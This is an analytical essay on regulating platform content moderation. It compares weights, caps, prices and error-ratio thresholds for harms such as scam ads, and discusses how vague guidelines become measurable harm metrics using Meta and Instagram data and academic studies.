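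European and American limits on regulating speech differ less than they first appear to. The Eleventh Circuit upheld Florida's age limit partly because it "doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary", as quoted in CBS News' *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14*, and a European judge could have written much the same. The European Court of Human Rights also leaves little room for restrictions on political speech. An authority on either continent can act against fraud and should leave political opinion alone. They differ mainly on content between these two, such as hate speech and health misinformation.

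### Rights and error rates

Some people would object to any exchange rate that affects speech. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, which defeat ordinary arguments about the general good. If officials may silence someone whenever the total benefit is large enough, that person never had a right to speak. Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia objected instead to balancing unlike things, which he compared to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

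Douek replies that moderation on this scale always produces mistakes, so somebody is already choosing how many to accept and which kinds. Her main example is Facebook's ban on ads for medical masks, announced in March 2020 to stop profiteering. Its software blocked volunteers sewing masks for hospitals while some scammers' ads kept running, and no setting would have avoided both mistakes.

The numbers support her view. Facebook removed more than 115 million items in the second quarter of 2023, excluding spam and fake accounts. The libertarian Cato Institute calculates that even if Facebook were right 99.9% of the time, it would have made nearly half a million mistakes that year.

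The strictest form of the objection fails because a platform that refused ever to remove an innocent post would have to give up automated removal, and people would then see the threats, scams and spam that the software now catches. Email users already accept this trade-off with spam filters, which regularly catch legitimate messages. Scalia's point is also weaker than it sounds, because judges who claim only to sort speech into categories have to weigh interests when they define the categories.

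But Dworkin's objection still applies. Criminal courts know that they will convict some innocent people. They limit these convictions by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt and allowing appeals, not by asking how much crime each extra conviction would prevent. An authority can protect speakers in a similar way, with a limit on wrongful removals and a right of appeal that no amount of prevented harm can override.

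A public decision about moderation also has to take into account who suffers the mistakes. Facebook once removed antiracist skinheads while trying to remove white supremacists, presumably because its software failed to distinguish between people who discuss the same things from opposite sides. An overall error rate of 1% could hide a much higher rate for such a group.

Companies can also use error rates as an excuse. In 2020 Facebook failed to remove an event page on which a militia asked people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called it an operational mistake. Users had reported the event 455 times, 66% of all event reports that day. No sensible error rate accounts for a failure like that, and outsiders couldn't tell that the whole system had failed until they had the figures.

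Platforms can reduce both missed harm and wrongful removals by spending revenue on more reviewers and faster appeals. The public can therefore decide how much a platform should spend on accuracy without any speaker having to lose anything. For lawful speech, this may be the only trade-off against revenue that an authority can safely put to the public.

It follows from Douek's argument that someone must choose the error rates, but not that government should. She thinks the state should define illegal content and mostly stay out of the rest. For lawful posts, she wants regulators to check that a platform's systems do what the company claims, much as bank supervisors check a bank's controls without approving each transaction. Her position does not support an authority setting removal thresholds for lawful opinions.

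### Governments that favour their own side

American politicians have pressed platforms both to remove less content and to remove more, usually to the benefit of their own side. The main sponsor of the Texas law complained that "West Coast oligarchs" were silencing conservative views. In June 2026 the Florida judge found that the governor's signing statement and numerous remarks by legislators showed "rather clearly" that Florida's law was meant to curb the platforms' supposed liberal bias. The FTC's orders against advertising agencies had a similar slant, at least in effect, because they removed a source of commercial pressure to moderate.

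Pressure for more removal is often informal, which makes it harder to challenge. Officials in the Biden administration urged platforms to take down posts about Covid and elections. The Cato Institute calls this kind of pressure "censorship by proxy". In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in the main lawsuit about it, *Murthy v. Missouri*, lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms or only tried to persuade them.

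The Trump administration had condemned that pressure but then applied its own. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Facebook had removed a large group page about immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted the company. She said people were using the page to target agents. Whether or not she was right, the department was asking Facebook to remove posts about the government's own officers. Tech Policy Press' *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* accuses both parties of being short-sighted about state power while they hold it.

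A government with formal power over the exchange rate between advertising revenue and harm could abuse it without censoring any opponent by name. It could define "election misinformation" to cover the other side's favourite claims, or tighten a threshold a month before a vote. The rate would look neutral because the bias would be in the definition of harm. Even fraud is open to some abuse, because a minister could call an opponent's fundraising ads deceptive, but a court can check whether donors were deceived into giving money.

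The Cato Institute concludes from dangers like these that government should leave moderation alone. It adds that groups who want posts removed lobby hard, while the loss of expression is spread across everyone else, so few people organise against it. An authority would face the same lobbying, though citizens' panels might resist it better than officials do. Cato's conclusion seems right, or nearly so, for lawful speech, but it is much less convincing for fraud. If government leaves fraud alone, it accepts the company's own rate, and officials can still press the company in private. A court could at least review a published rule about illegal ads.

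### A test for the agenda

An authority should put a proposal to the public only if it can answer yes to each of these questions.

1. Does the law already forbid the content? If not, does the proposal work without anyone judging what a post says, for example by limiting autoplay or by paying for better appeals?
2. Can someone outside the government, such as a court, check whether an item really was illegal or a feature really did harm?
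3. Would the officials behind the proposal accept it if their opponents ran the authority?
4. Can the authority measure wrongful removals, including how they fall on different groups, and can the people affected appeal?
5. Has the authority ruled out gentler measures that would do as well?

A threshold for scam ads can be put to a public decision. So can a limit on night-time notifications for children, if the evidence of harm is good enough and the courts continue to rule as they do now. A rule to demote misleading claims about immigration cannot, because it fails the first question, regardless of how much harm it might prevent or how little revenue it would cost.

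Some items, such as faked videos of politicians, need to be split. If an ad uses a faked video of a senator to sell a worthless investment, the authority can count it as fraud because it takes people's money by deception, and the same rule would apply whatever the senator's party. If someone posts a faked video of the same senator giving a speech about taxes and asks nobody for money, the authority should leave it off the agenda unless a law on impersonation or defamation already covers it.

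## Choosing the form of the decision: a weight, a cap, a price or an error ratio

An authority that is allowed to decide about scam ads has to put its decision in a form that a moderation system can follow. It can give harm a weight in the system's objective, cap the harm, charge the platform for it, or say how many missed scams are as bad as one honest ad removed by mistake. If the authority knew the whole trade-off curve, it could usually reach the same result with a weight, a cap or a price. In practice it will know the curve only roughly, so the form affects how much harm people suffer and how much revenue the platform loses.

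### A weight on harm

Let *R* be the platform's revenue and *H* its measured harm. With a weighted objective, the moderation system uses whichever setting makes *R* − λ*H* largest, where λ is the exchange rate between harm and revenue. Suppose the platform has four settings, with revenue and harm both indexed to 100 at the laxest one (all figures are invented).

| Setting | Revenue | Harm | *R* − 0.1*H* | *R* − 0.3*H* | *R* − 1*H* |
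|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 99 | 70 | **92** | 78 | 29 |
| C | 96 | 50 | 91 | **81** | 46 |
| D | 90 | 40 | 86 | 78 | **50** |

The best setting is B when λ is 0.1, C when it is 0.3 and D when it is 1. Comparing neighbouring rows shows where the best setting changes. Moving from A to B gives up 1 of revenue to avoid 30 of harm, or about 0.03 of revenue per unit of harm avoided. Moving from B to C costs 0.15 per unit, and moving from C to D costs 0.6, so anyone whose exchange rate lies between 0.15 and 0.6 wants C. People can therefore disagree about the rate by a factor of four and still want the same setting, which is encouraging for a public process.

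It also means that evenly spaced weights are a poor set of options. Of the ten weights 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, one leads to B, four to C, four to D and none to A, while 0.6 produces a tie between C and D. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), a tutorial on recommender systems that pursue several goals at once, gives the same warning about evenly spaced weights in general.

The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the harm measure. Suppose a law required revenue and safety to count equally. With the indexes above, λ would be 1, which leads to D. If the platform instead reported harm on a scale from 0 to 10, equal weights would have the effect of a λ of 0.1 on the old scale, and the platform could lawfully choose B. The authority therefore has to fix the scale of the harm measure along with the weight.

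### A cap, and the price inside it

With a cap, the platform earns as much as it can while keeping *H* at or below a limit, *h*. If *h* is 50, both C and D comply, and the platform chooses C because C earns more.

A cap also implies an exchange rate between revenue and harm. Economists call it the shadow price: the revenue the platform would gain if the authority loosened the cap by one unit. On a smooth trade-off curve, it is the slope at the cap. With only four settings, it is a range. Loosening the cap from 50 to 70 would earn the platform 3 more, or 0.15 per unit of harm, and tightening it to 40 would cost 6, or 0.6 per unit. An authority that sets the cap at 50 is therefore acting as if its exchange rate were between 0.15 and 0.6. It should calculate this range before it decides, because people who support "halve the harm" may not accept the exchange rate it implies.

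Meta's revenue guardrail was also a cap, but on lost revenue. In the table, a limit of 1 leads to B and a limit of 4 leads to C. The amount of harm then depends on how much revenue loss the cap allows.

If we add a fifth setting, E, with revenue of 98 and harm of 65, a platform with a cap of 65 chooses it, since B is over the limit and C and D earn less. But no weight leads to E, because no value of λ makes it better than both B and C. E earns 1 less than B and does 5 less harm, so it is better than B only if λ is at least 0.2. It earns 2 more than C and does 15 more harm, so it is better than C only if λ is at most about 0.13.

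On a graph with harm on the horizontal axis and revenue on the vertical axis, a straight line from B to C passes slightly above E, with a revenue of 98.25 at a harm of 65. Maximising *R* − λ*H* is like sliding a ruler with slope λ up the graph until it touches the last available point. That point can be B or C, but never E, because E lies below the line between them.

*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a chat interface for this kind of problem, calls points like E "unsupported". *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on the computer-aided design of structures, gives the general rule. If the region behind the trade-off curve is convex, meaning it has no dents, every efficient point can be reached with some set of weights. If it has dents, some parts of the curve can't be reached with any weights. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and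 Decision Making* (2024) describes the worst case, a curve that bends inward along its whole length. Weights then lead only to the two ends. An authority that slowly raised λ on such a platform would see no change at first, then a jump from the laxest setting to the strictest.

Engineers who meet this problem often use caps instead. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) uses a cap, called an "ε-constraint", to search for good designs on curves with dents.

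The dent may matter less for moderation than the geometry suggests, because the platform can alternate between settings. If it ran setting B three days out of four and C on the fourth, its average harm would be 65 and its average revenue 98.25, which beats E. A platform that wanted the most revenue would do this if the cap applied to a monthly average. The dent matters for choices that a platform cannot alternate from day to day, such as whether to build a system that checks every advertiser's identity.

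### A price on harm

If the platform pays a charge of *t* for each unit of harm, it keeps *R* − *tH*. This is the weighted objective with *t* in place of λ, so a charge of 0.3 leads to C.

The forms differ, however, in how much money the platform keeps. At C, a platform under a cap keeps its full revenue of 96, while one charged 0.3 per unit pays 15 and keeps 81. The 15 isn't a loss to society, because the authority can spend it or return it to the public, but the platform will fight a charge harder than a cap because it loses that money. Under a weight without a charge, the platform keeps 96 but still prefers A, so the authority has to check that the system follows the objective. Under a charge, the platform's own interest leads it to C, as long as nobody falsifies *H*.

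A charge also gives the platform a reason to keep reducing harm. Suppose a new tool would cut harm at C from 50 to 45 and cost 1 in revenue. A platform paying 0.3 per unit of harm would save 1.5 and adopt the tool, but a platform with a cap of 50 already complies and has no reason to adopt it.

### Cap or price when costs are uncertain

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gave economists their standard way of choosing between a cap and a price. He starts with the case of complete knowledge, where the choice makes no difference. For any quantity the regulator might order, some price would lead a profit-seeking firm to the same quantity, given the usual convexity assumption. The choice matters when costs are uncertain, because the regulator has to commit before the firm learns its true costs and responds. Weitzman later wrote in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018)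 that a price fixes the marginal cost and lets the quantity vary, while a cap does the reverse.

Suppose that preventing a million fraudulent views a day is worth $10,000 to the public (the $10 per thousand used earlier), however many the platform already prevents. The authority expects preventing the tenth million to cost the platform $10,000 in revenue, and each further million to cost $1,000 more than the last. But its estimate could be $3,000 too high or too low.

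The authority can set a cap that forces the platform to prevent 10 million views a day, or it can charge the platform $10,000 per million views. If prevention costs $3,000 per million more than expected, the platform should prevent only 7 million. The charge leads it to do so, while the cap makes it prevent another 3 million at a cost above their value, which wastes about $4,500 a day. If prevention costs $3,000 per million less than expected, the platform should prevent 13 million. The charge again produces the right amount, and the cap again wastes about $4,500 a day.

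The result reverses if the value of further reductions falls quickly. Suppose the tenth million is still worth $10,000, but each million is worth $4,000 less than the one before. When costs are high, the best amount is now 9.4 million. The cap, at ten million, loses only $900 a day. Under the charge, the platform stops at seven million, and the loss is $14,400 a day.

Weitzman's formula covers both cases. Let *C″* be the rate at which marginal cost rises and *B″* the rate at which marginal benefit changes, which is zero or negative. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. The expected advantage of the price is

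Δ = σ²(*B″* + *C″*) / 2*C″*²

In thousands of dollars, σ² here is 9 and *C″* is 1. The price's advantage over the cap is 4.5 when *B″* is 0. When *B″* is −4, the advantage is −13.5, which is the gap between the two losses above. The price is better than the cap when marginal costs are steeper than marginal benefits, and worse when they are less steep.

Fraud looks like a case for a price. The last person to lose their savings suffers about as much as the first, so the marginal benefit of preventing fraud should be fairly flat. Other harms have a tipping point, and a cap is safer near it. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Online, the tipping point might be the volume of threats that drives a candidate out of an election, or the share of ads that are scams at which people stop trusting any ad.

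Several of Weitzman's other results bear on moderation:

- Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect the choice unless it goes together with uncertainty about costs. If harm is worst when prevention is most expensive, the cap gains. This could happen before Christmas, when ad space is valuable and scammers target shoppers. A charge would let the platform relax its efforts in exactly those weeks.
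- If marginal costs are almost flat, a small error in the price produces a large error in the quantity. Weitzman thought that prices could go disastrously wrong more often than quantities, and that cautious planners would often prefer a cap for that reason.
- A price gains when it covers many firms with different costs, because each firm then reduces harm up to the same marginal cost. Separate caps would make one platform spend heavily on reductions that another could have made cheaply.

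Environmental regulators get some of that last advantage from tradable permits, which let firms with high costs buy allowances from firms with low costs. An authority should be wary of letting a platform trade one kind of harm for another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's model, finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. When the goods' benefits are independent, tradable limits are never the best choice. Reducing ads for illegal casinos does not help someone who lost money to a fake investment, so a separate cap for each kind of harm makes more sense.

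A platform also should not necessarily be free to save unused allowances for a later month. In Weitzman's two-period model from 2018, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than a limit that firms can shift over time.

Weitzman argues that finding the right price generally takes the same knowledge of costs and benefits as finding the right quantity, although economists often recommend prices on the grounds that they require less information. An important exception for a democratic process is the case where marginal benefits are flat. The right price is then the value of avoiding a unit of harm, which the public can supply. People will want to know how their answer would affect the platform, but an error in estimating the platform's costs will not make the price wrong.

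### An error ratio

The authority can also leave money out of the rule and compare mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of removing an innocent item and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one. An item has a classifier score of *p*, the probability that it is harmful. If the system removes it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If the system leaves it up, the expected cost is *pM*. Removal is the better choice when

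(1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *pM*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. The threshold also determines the ratio, since *F*/*M* equals *p*/(1 − *p*) at that point. For Meta's 95% rule, the ratio is 19.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version, which also allows correct decisions to have costs. *F* is the extra cost of removing an innocent item compared with leaving it up, and *M* is the extra cost of leaving up a harmful one compared with removing it. Only the ratio of *F* to *M* affects the decision, so the public can answer "How many missed scams are as bad as one honest ad blocked?" without putting a dollar figure on either error.

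People easily make mistakes when they fill in the costs. Elkan's example is a data set about German bank loans, which came with a table of costs. Refusing a good customer cost 1, lending to a bad one cost 5, and both correct decisions cost nothing. But a bank that refuses a loan keeps its money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so refusing a good customer and refusing a bad one should have had the same cost.

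The authority also has to say whether revenue from scam ads counts, because the public's exchange rate does not settle the threshold by itself. Suppose an ad would earn the platform $40 more than its replacement and, if it is fraudulent, would do harm that the public values at $100. If revenue from fraud counts, *F* is $40 and *M* is $60, because missing the scam also earns the platform $40. The threshold is then 40%, the same as under the exchange-rate rule in the first section. If the authority does not count revenue from fraud, *M* is the full $100 and the threshold falls to about 29%.

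A single ratio also has to suit items of different sizes. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, while refusing an honest one costs it $20 in annoyance, whatever the size of the payment. On his figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%. A single ratio may be adequate for individual ads because lost revenue and harm both grow with the number of views. Banning an advertiser is different because the harm from a fraudulent account grows with its reach, but an honest small business may suffer as badly from a ban as a large one. The authority might therefore want a lower ratio for large accounts.

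One of the derivation's two assumptions is that scores are calibrated, which means that among items scoring 0.8, about 80% really are harmful. Elkan notes that some common classifiers give scores too close to 0 or 1, though they usually rank items in the right order, and he recommends finding the threshold by experiment. If only 80% of the ads that score 0.95 are fraudulent, a platform that acts at 0.95 has a ratio of 4, not 19. An inspector can check this by sampling ads that scored just above the threshold and counting the scams.

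The derivation also assumes that the system can only remove an item or leave it alone. Suppose it can also demote items, which prevents three quarters of the harm, and that demoting an innocent post does 40% as much damage as removing it, because people can still find it. With the ratio still at 4, the system should demote items at about 68% confidence and remove them only at about 91%. Applying the simple formula to the 91% threshold would give a ratio of nearly 10. The figure of 19 for Meta probably overstates its ratio in the same way, because its penalty bids are a milder alternative to a ban.

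### Targets and weights on a simulated platform

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) tests a form that combines features of a weight and a cap. It borrows from control theory, the engineering of devices such as thermostats that measure a system, compare it with a target and correct it. The designer sets a target for each property of the platform and a weight for each target. The moderation system then chooses actions that keep the weighted sum of the squared deviations from these targets small. Deviations are relative, so a property 20% away from its target adds 0.04 to the sum if its weight is 1.

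Squaring makes the exchange rate depend on how far harm is from its target. A small excess adds almost nothing to the penalty, but a large one adds a lot. Squaring also makes it possible to find settings that no fixed weight can reach. In the invented table, the best setting is E when the targets are 100 for revenue and 50 for harm and the weight on revenue is 100 times the weight on harm. As written, the formula also penalises a platform for being less harmful than its target, so an authority would want to count only the excess.

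The simulated platform had 10,000 users and ran for 100 steps. For each post, the moderator could do nothing, warn the user, demote the post, remove it or ban the user, with effects based on earlier studies of real platforms. The three properties were harmfulness, activity (the number of posts) and engagement. Tessa and colleagues set the targets for activity and engagement at their unmoderated levels, and the target for harmfulness well below its unmoderated level.

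With equal weights, the best of the feedback systems ended with a total loss of 0.06. A simple rule that matched each sanction to the severity of the post scored 0.32. Removing every post above a threshold of 0.7 scored 0.65, which was worse than the 0.46 for no moderation at all. But whoever sets the weights decides that last comparison, because the loss without moderation comes entirely from harmfulness and the loss from the removal rule comes entirely from activity and engagement. If harmfulness counted more than about 1.4 times as much as each of the others, the removal rule would be better than no moderation.

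Tessa and colleagues also tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on harmfulness. The total loss stayed fairly stable and was highest when all the weights were equal. They suggest that unequal weights give the system clearer priorities. An authority would need to know how much harm fell when its weight rose, but this can't be worked out from the total loss, which combines all the properties. Stricter targets for harmfulness made little difference until the strictest, an average of 0.1 per post. Neither feedback system could meet that target, so losses rose sharply.

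Another weight, on proportionality, set the penalty for sanctions too harsh or too mild for the post. The systems often used sanctions outside the proper range when this weight was low, and mostly kept to the range when it was higher. Even then, a system can break the range if the gain elsewhere is large enough, so an authority that wants to protect speakers whatever the benefits would need a hard limit instead. The paper shows how to add a hard limit on the cost of moderation alongside the weights, but does not test one.

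The length of the forecast also mattered. One of the systems banned many users early on when it forecast at most one step ahead. Bans largely disappeared when it forecast 50 steps ahead, because it then counted the posts that bans would prevent. An authority that sets weights should therefore also set the period over which the platform adds up harm and revenue.

None of this shows what would happen to a company's income, because the simulation does not model revenue and uses activity as a proxy for the platform's economic interest. It also leaves out how users influence one another. Tessa and colleagues say that their framework does not settle what society should optimise.

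### A tax inside the feed

Lee and Sundaram (2026), in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, put the price on users instead. On their imagined network, software bids users' credits for places in their followers' feeds. A tax transfers credits from users whose posts are low quality, for example toxic or false, to users whose posts are better.

A social planner sets the tax rate and a ceiling on how many credits anyone can hold. If a post has quality *q* between 0 and 1, the tax takes a share of the user's budget equal to the rate times (1 − *q*)². At the full rate, a user with a post of quality 0.3 loses 49% of an ordinary budget, and one with a post of quality 0.7 loses 9%.

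In simulations on networks of 100 users, a high tax only modestly raised the average quality of the posts people saw, partly because users with good posts soon reached the ceiling and the surplus went back to users with bad ones. Sorting each feed by quality worked better on this measure, although it ignored how much users valued the attention their posts received. Groups of users could also gain at others' expense by misreporting how much they valued that attention. Taxes reduced this gain but did not remove it.

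Unlike a harm price, this tax falls on users, who pay it in credits. The platform pays nothing, so it still has the same reasons to prefer engaging posts. A government that set such a tax on false but lawful posts would also be penalising opinions. The design suits paid advertising better, where an authority could require a surcharge on suspicious bids, provided the platform did not keep the money.

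### Matching the form to the harm

A cap is the easiest form to explain. People can understand "no more than 20 fraudulent views in every 10,000" without knowing any economics, and an inspector only has to check whether the platform exceeds it. Weitzman points out that a price is at a disadvantage where measuring a quantity precisely is hard but a pass-or-fail test is easy. However, the authority may pick a cap that nobody can meet. In the table, no setting complies with a cap of 30, so the platform would have to break the rule or close the service, whereas under a weight or a price it would always have a permitted option.

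A price suits harm that adds up steadily across many platforms, and it keeps working as technology improves. But it lets a company pay to continue causing harm, which many people will find offensive when the harm is a crime. It also encourages lobbying. Weitzman notes that an agency that can adjust a price may be more flexible than a legislature that sets quantities, but also more likely to give in to special interests.

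If a charge is politically impossible, a weight can lead to the same setting without taking revenue from the platform. The authority then needs access to the system, because a company can optimize for a different objective from the one it announces.

An error ratio is the natural form for protecting people whose posts or ads the system removes by mistake, but it doesn't limit the total harm. If scammers submit twice as many ads, the system still uses the same score threshold for removal, and the number that get through may double.

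An authority can combine these forms. Weitzman notes that a price with limits on quantity, if the regulator sets both correctly, must do at least as well as a price or a cap alone, because each is a special case of the combination. With all five settings available, a charge of 0.1 leads the platform to B, and adding a cap of 65 moves it to E. Lee and Sundaram's ceiling shows how a badly chosen limit can weaken a tax, so the authority should test the parts together.

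For scam ads, the best combination is probably a price on harm set at the public's exchange rate, a cap somewhat above the harm the authority expects at that price, and a separate limit on the number of honest ads blocked. In ordinary months, the price would be the main control on harm. The cap would take effect if the authority had badly underestimated the platform's costs, or if a wave of fraud arrived when advertising was most profitable.

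## Turning a broad guideline into a measure of harm

A weight, a cap and a price all apply to *H*, the measure of harm. Legislators usually start with a phrase such as "reduce hatred" or "protect users from fraud". To turn that phrase into *H*, somebody has to decide what the concept covers, write a definition, pick examples, pay people to label real posts or ads, train a classifier on the labels and add up the results. Every step involves a value choice, and some of these can matter more than the exchange rate between revenue and harm.

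### From a phrase to a set of labels

"Hatred" can mean what an author feels, what a post says or its effect on readers. An authority that wants citizens to dislike each other less should measure attitudes. If it wants members of a minority to be able to post without abuse, it should measure how much abuse they receive. The two aims can call for different actions. For example, hiding abusive replies from everyone except their target might improve attitudes without helping the target.

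Fraud is easier to define because it involves an event, in which someone hands over money because of a lie. The authority still has to decide whether to count attempts that deceive nobody.

The written definition determines which ads count as harmful. Meta's estimate of its revenue from scams and banned goods included ads for illegal casinos, but an illegal casino that pays its winners breaks the law without defrauding anyone. A definition of fraud that excluded illegal casinos would give a lower figure for the same ads.

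Hatred is harder to define. In a 2021 survey, Instagram asked users whether they had seen anyone "discriminating against people" because of their gender, religion, race, sexual orientation or another part of their identity, according to a slide deck made public in a lawsuit (Instagram, 2024). Some people would say yes about a post defending a men-only club, and others only about slurs. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, draws on workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. She concludes that companies that look for a single set of global rules end up with ones that are vague and centred on the West.

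When the definition is unclear, labellers turn to the examples, so whoever picks the examples can change what counts as harm without changing the definition. If every example of hatred contains a slur, labellers will look for slurs and let through a polite post arguing that some group is less than human. For fraud, an ad that uses a celebrity's face without permission to sell a product that exists and works would help show where the boundary lies.

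The authority must also decide whose labels count. Suppose one person in five recognises a coded insult, and most of those who do belong to the group it targets. If five randomly chosen labellers vote on a post containing the insult, a majority will recognise it only about 6% of the time. Majority voting therefore discards what the targets know. Using only the targets' labels solves that problem but gives one group control over a rule that binds everybody.

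Labellers may disagree about a suspicious ad too, but whether the goods arrive usually settles the question. An authority can check the labels against refunds and bank complaints a few weeks later and correct any that were wrong. But people can know all the facts and still disagree about what counts as hatred.

### From the labels to a number

A classifier learns from the labels, including their mistakes. If labellers passed polite racism, the classifier will pass it across the whole platform.

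The authority should not measure the platform's performance with the same classifier that blocks content. If the classifier cannot recognise a new kind of scam, the scam will be neither blocked nor counted. It is safer to sample views at random and have people label what appeared in them.

These samples have to be large because the harms are rare. If people label 10,000 ad views and find 20 fraudulent ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 31 per 10,000. With 100,000 views and 200 fraudulent ones, the range narrows to about 17 to 23. Labelling errors also matter more when a harm is rare. If the true rate is 20 per 10,000, labellers who wrongly flag one in a thousand views of honest ads add about 10 false cases per 10,000, which inflates the measure by half.

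Finally, the authority adds up the results, which requires a unit. Three hypothetical scams show how much the choice of unit matters.

| Scam | Views | Victims | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle pills | 1,000,000 | 200 | €30 | €6,000 |
| Fake concert tickets | 100,000 | 1,000 | €80 | €80,000 |
| Fake investment | 50,000 | 20 | €20,000 | €400,000 |

A platform will start with the pills if it has to reduce views of fraud, with the tickets if it has to reduce the number of victims, and with the investment if it has to reduce losses. Counting victims treats a lost €30 as equal to a lost pension, while counting euros treats one rich investor's loss as equal to the loss of several poor families' savings.

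Views are the easiest to count, because the platform logs them, while many victims never come forward. A reasonable compromise is to count views but weight each kind of scam by its average loss per view, which the authority can estimate from bank and police data. A view of the fake investment in the table would then count for €8, a view of the tickets for 80 cents and a view of the pills for less than a cent.

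Hatred has no such natural unit. If a threat of violence counts the same as a sneer, the platform can meet its target by removing sneers, which are more common. Counting the threat as 50 sneers would require someone to justify that number.

Instagram's researchers ran into a related problem when they ranked 22 kinds of bad experience. Seeing too many political posts ranked 12th by the share of users who said they had experienced it in the past week. Its rank rose to seventh when they multiplied that share by how often it happened. They also counted every answer of ten or more times as ten, so someone who saw bullying a hundred times that week counted the same as someone who saw it ten times.

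### Three measures of one platform

Meta's main public measure of harm is "prevalence", the share of views that contain something against its rules. In a 2019 post quoted in the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2023), a lawsuit by 33 American states, the company compared it to measuring pollutants in the air. The comparison has some merit, because a post that nobody sees does little harm and a sample of views does not depend on anyone complaining. When Meta extended the measure to bullying, *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) called it a benchmark for the company to work against.

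Meta also asks users about their experiences. In the 2021 survey, Instagram asked each person whether five problems, drawn at random from its list of 22, had happened in the last seven days, earlier or never. Almost 240,000 users took part, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

The two measures give very different results. The figures below for bullying and self-harm come from the State of Tennessee's *Civil Enforcement Complaint*, and those for hate speech come from the 33 states' lawsuit and a Social Media Today report on it.

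| Harm | Share of views that broke Meta's rules | Instagram users who said they had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying, 2021 | 0.05–0.06% | 28.3% |
| Self-harm, 2021 | under 0.05% | 6.7% |
| Hate speech, survey of 2020 | 0.10–0.11% | 19.3% |

The hate speech figure for views covers Meta's platforms together and may come from a different period. The bullying figures are a closer match, since both are for Instagram in mid-2021.

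Tennessee argues that prevalence misleads the public. Arturo Béjar, a former director of engineering at Meta, testified that he believed executives focused on prevalence because it gave a distorted picture of safety.

But the two columns have different denominators, and a small share of views can reach a large share of people. If 0.055% of views contain bullying and it is spread evenly across users, someone who sees 600 items in a week has about a 28% chance of seeing it at least once. Many users must see more than that, since 600 a week is fewer than 90 a day. Bullying actually clusters, so it would reach fewer people than this calculation suggests. Still, both figures could be accurate, so the gap alone does not prove that Meta's rules miss most bullying.

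There is better evidence that prevalence misses some bullying. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that its bullying figure covers only cases that reviewers can judge without understanding the context more deeply. Instagram's survey question covered insults, threats, inappropriate contact, damage to someone's reputation and leaving someone out. If classmates post party pictures to make one girl feel left out, she may well answer yes, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the pictures that she had been excluded.

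Surveys have faults too, because people forget things, misjudge dates and disagree about what counts as an insult. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). But an internal Meta memo called an older survey "our north star, ground-truth measurement", and that survey's results were in the same range as those of the 2021 survey, according to notes on Béjar's documents from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2023).

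An authority could find out how much of the gap comes from definitions by asking people who say they saw bullying to point to the post, and having reviewers check it against the platform's rules.

Neither measure shows what happens to people afterwards. For that, the authority needs data on outcomes in the population, such as rates of depression, trust between groups or money lost to fraud. The states' complaint quotes a Meta presentation from March 2019, which concluded that the "average net effect" of its platforms on users was "slightly negative", although moderate use could be good for young people. An average can hide large losses among a minority of users. If nine users in ten gain 1 point of well-being and the tenth loses 11, the average falls by only 0.2.

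The three measures are easier to reconcile for fraud, because they follow one chain from a view to a victim to a loss. If an authority found that views were falling but losses were steady, it would know to check whether more viewers were becoming victims or each victim was losing more. Hatred has no such chain, and a country's hate crimes could rise for reasons unrelated to any platform.

### A political-science scale inside the feed

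Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, tried to make the ranking of posts account for a social outcome. They turned a scale that social scientists already use into instructions for scoring posts, and had a language model apply them. They call the result a "societal objective function".

They chose a scale of anti-democratic attitudes that Voelkel and colleagues had used to test 25 interventions on 32,059 people. It has eight parts:

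- dislike of the other party's supporters, or partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- approval of violence against the other side
- willingness to elect their own party's candidates despite undemocratic behaviour
- resistance to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix socially with the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

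The scale measures people's attitudes, so Jia and colleagues adapted it to posts by judging how far each post would promote each attitude in its audience. They scored each attitude from 1 for no sign to 3 for a strong sign, and the eight scores add up to a total between 8 and 24. For partisan animosity, they looked for name-calling and for emotional or exaggerated language. A post scored 1 if it had neither, 2 if it had one and 3 if it had both.

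Two members of the team scored 405 political posts from Facebook this way. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that two colleagues applied the rules alike, but not whether a given post makes its readers more hostile. The experiments don't show that either, because they tested whole feeds, not single posts.

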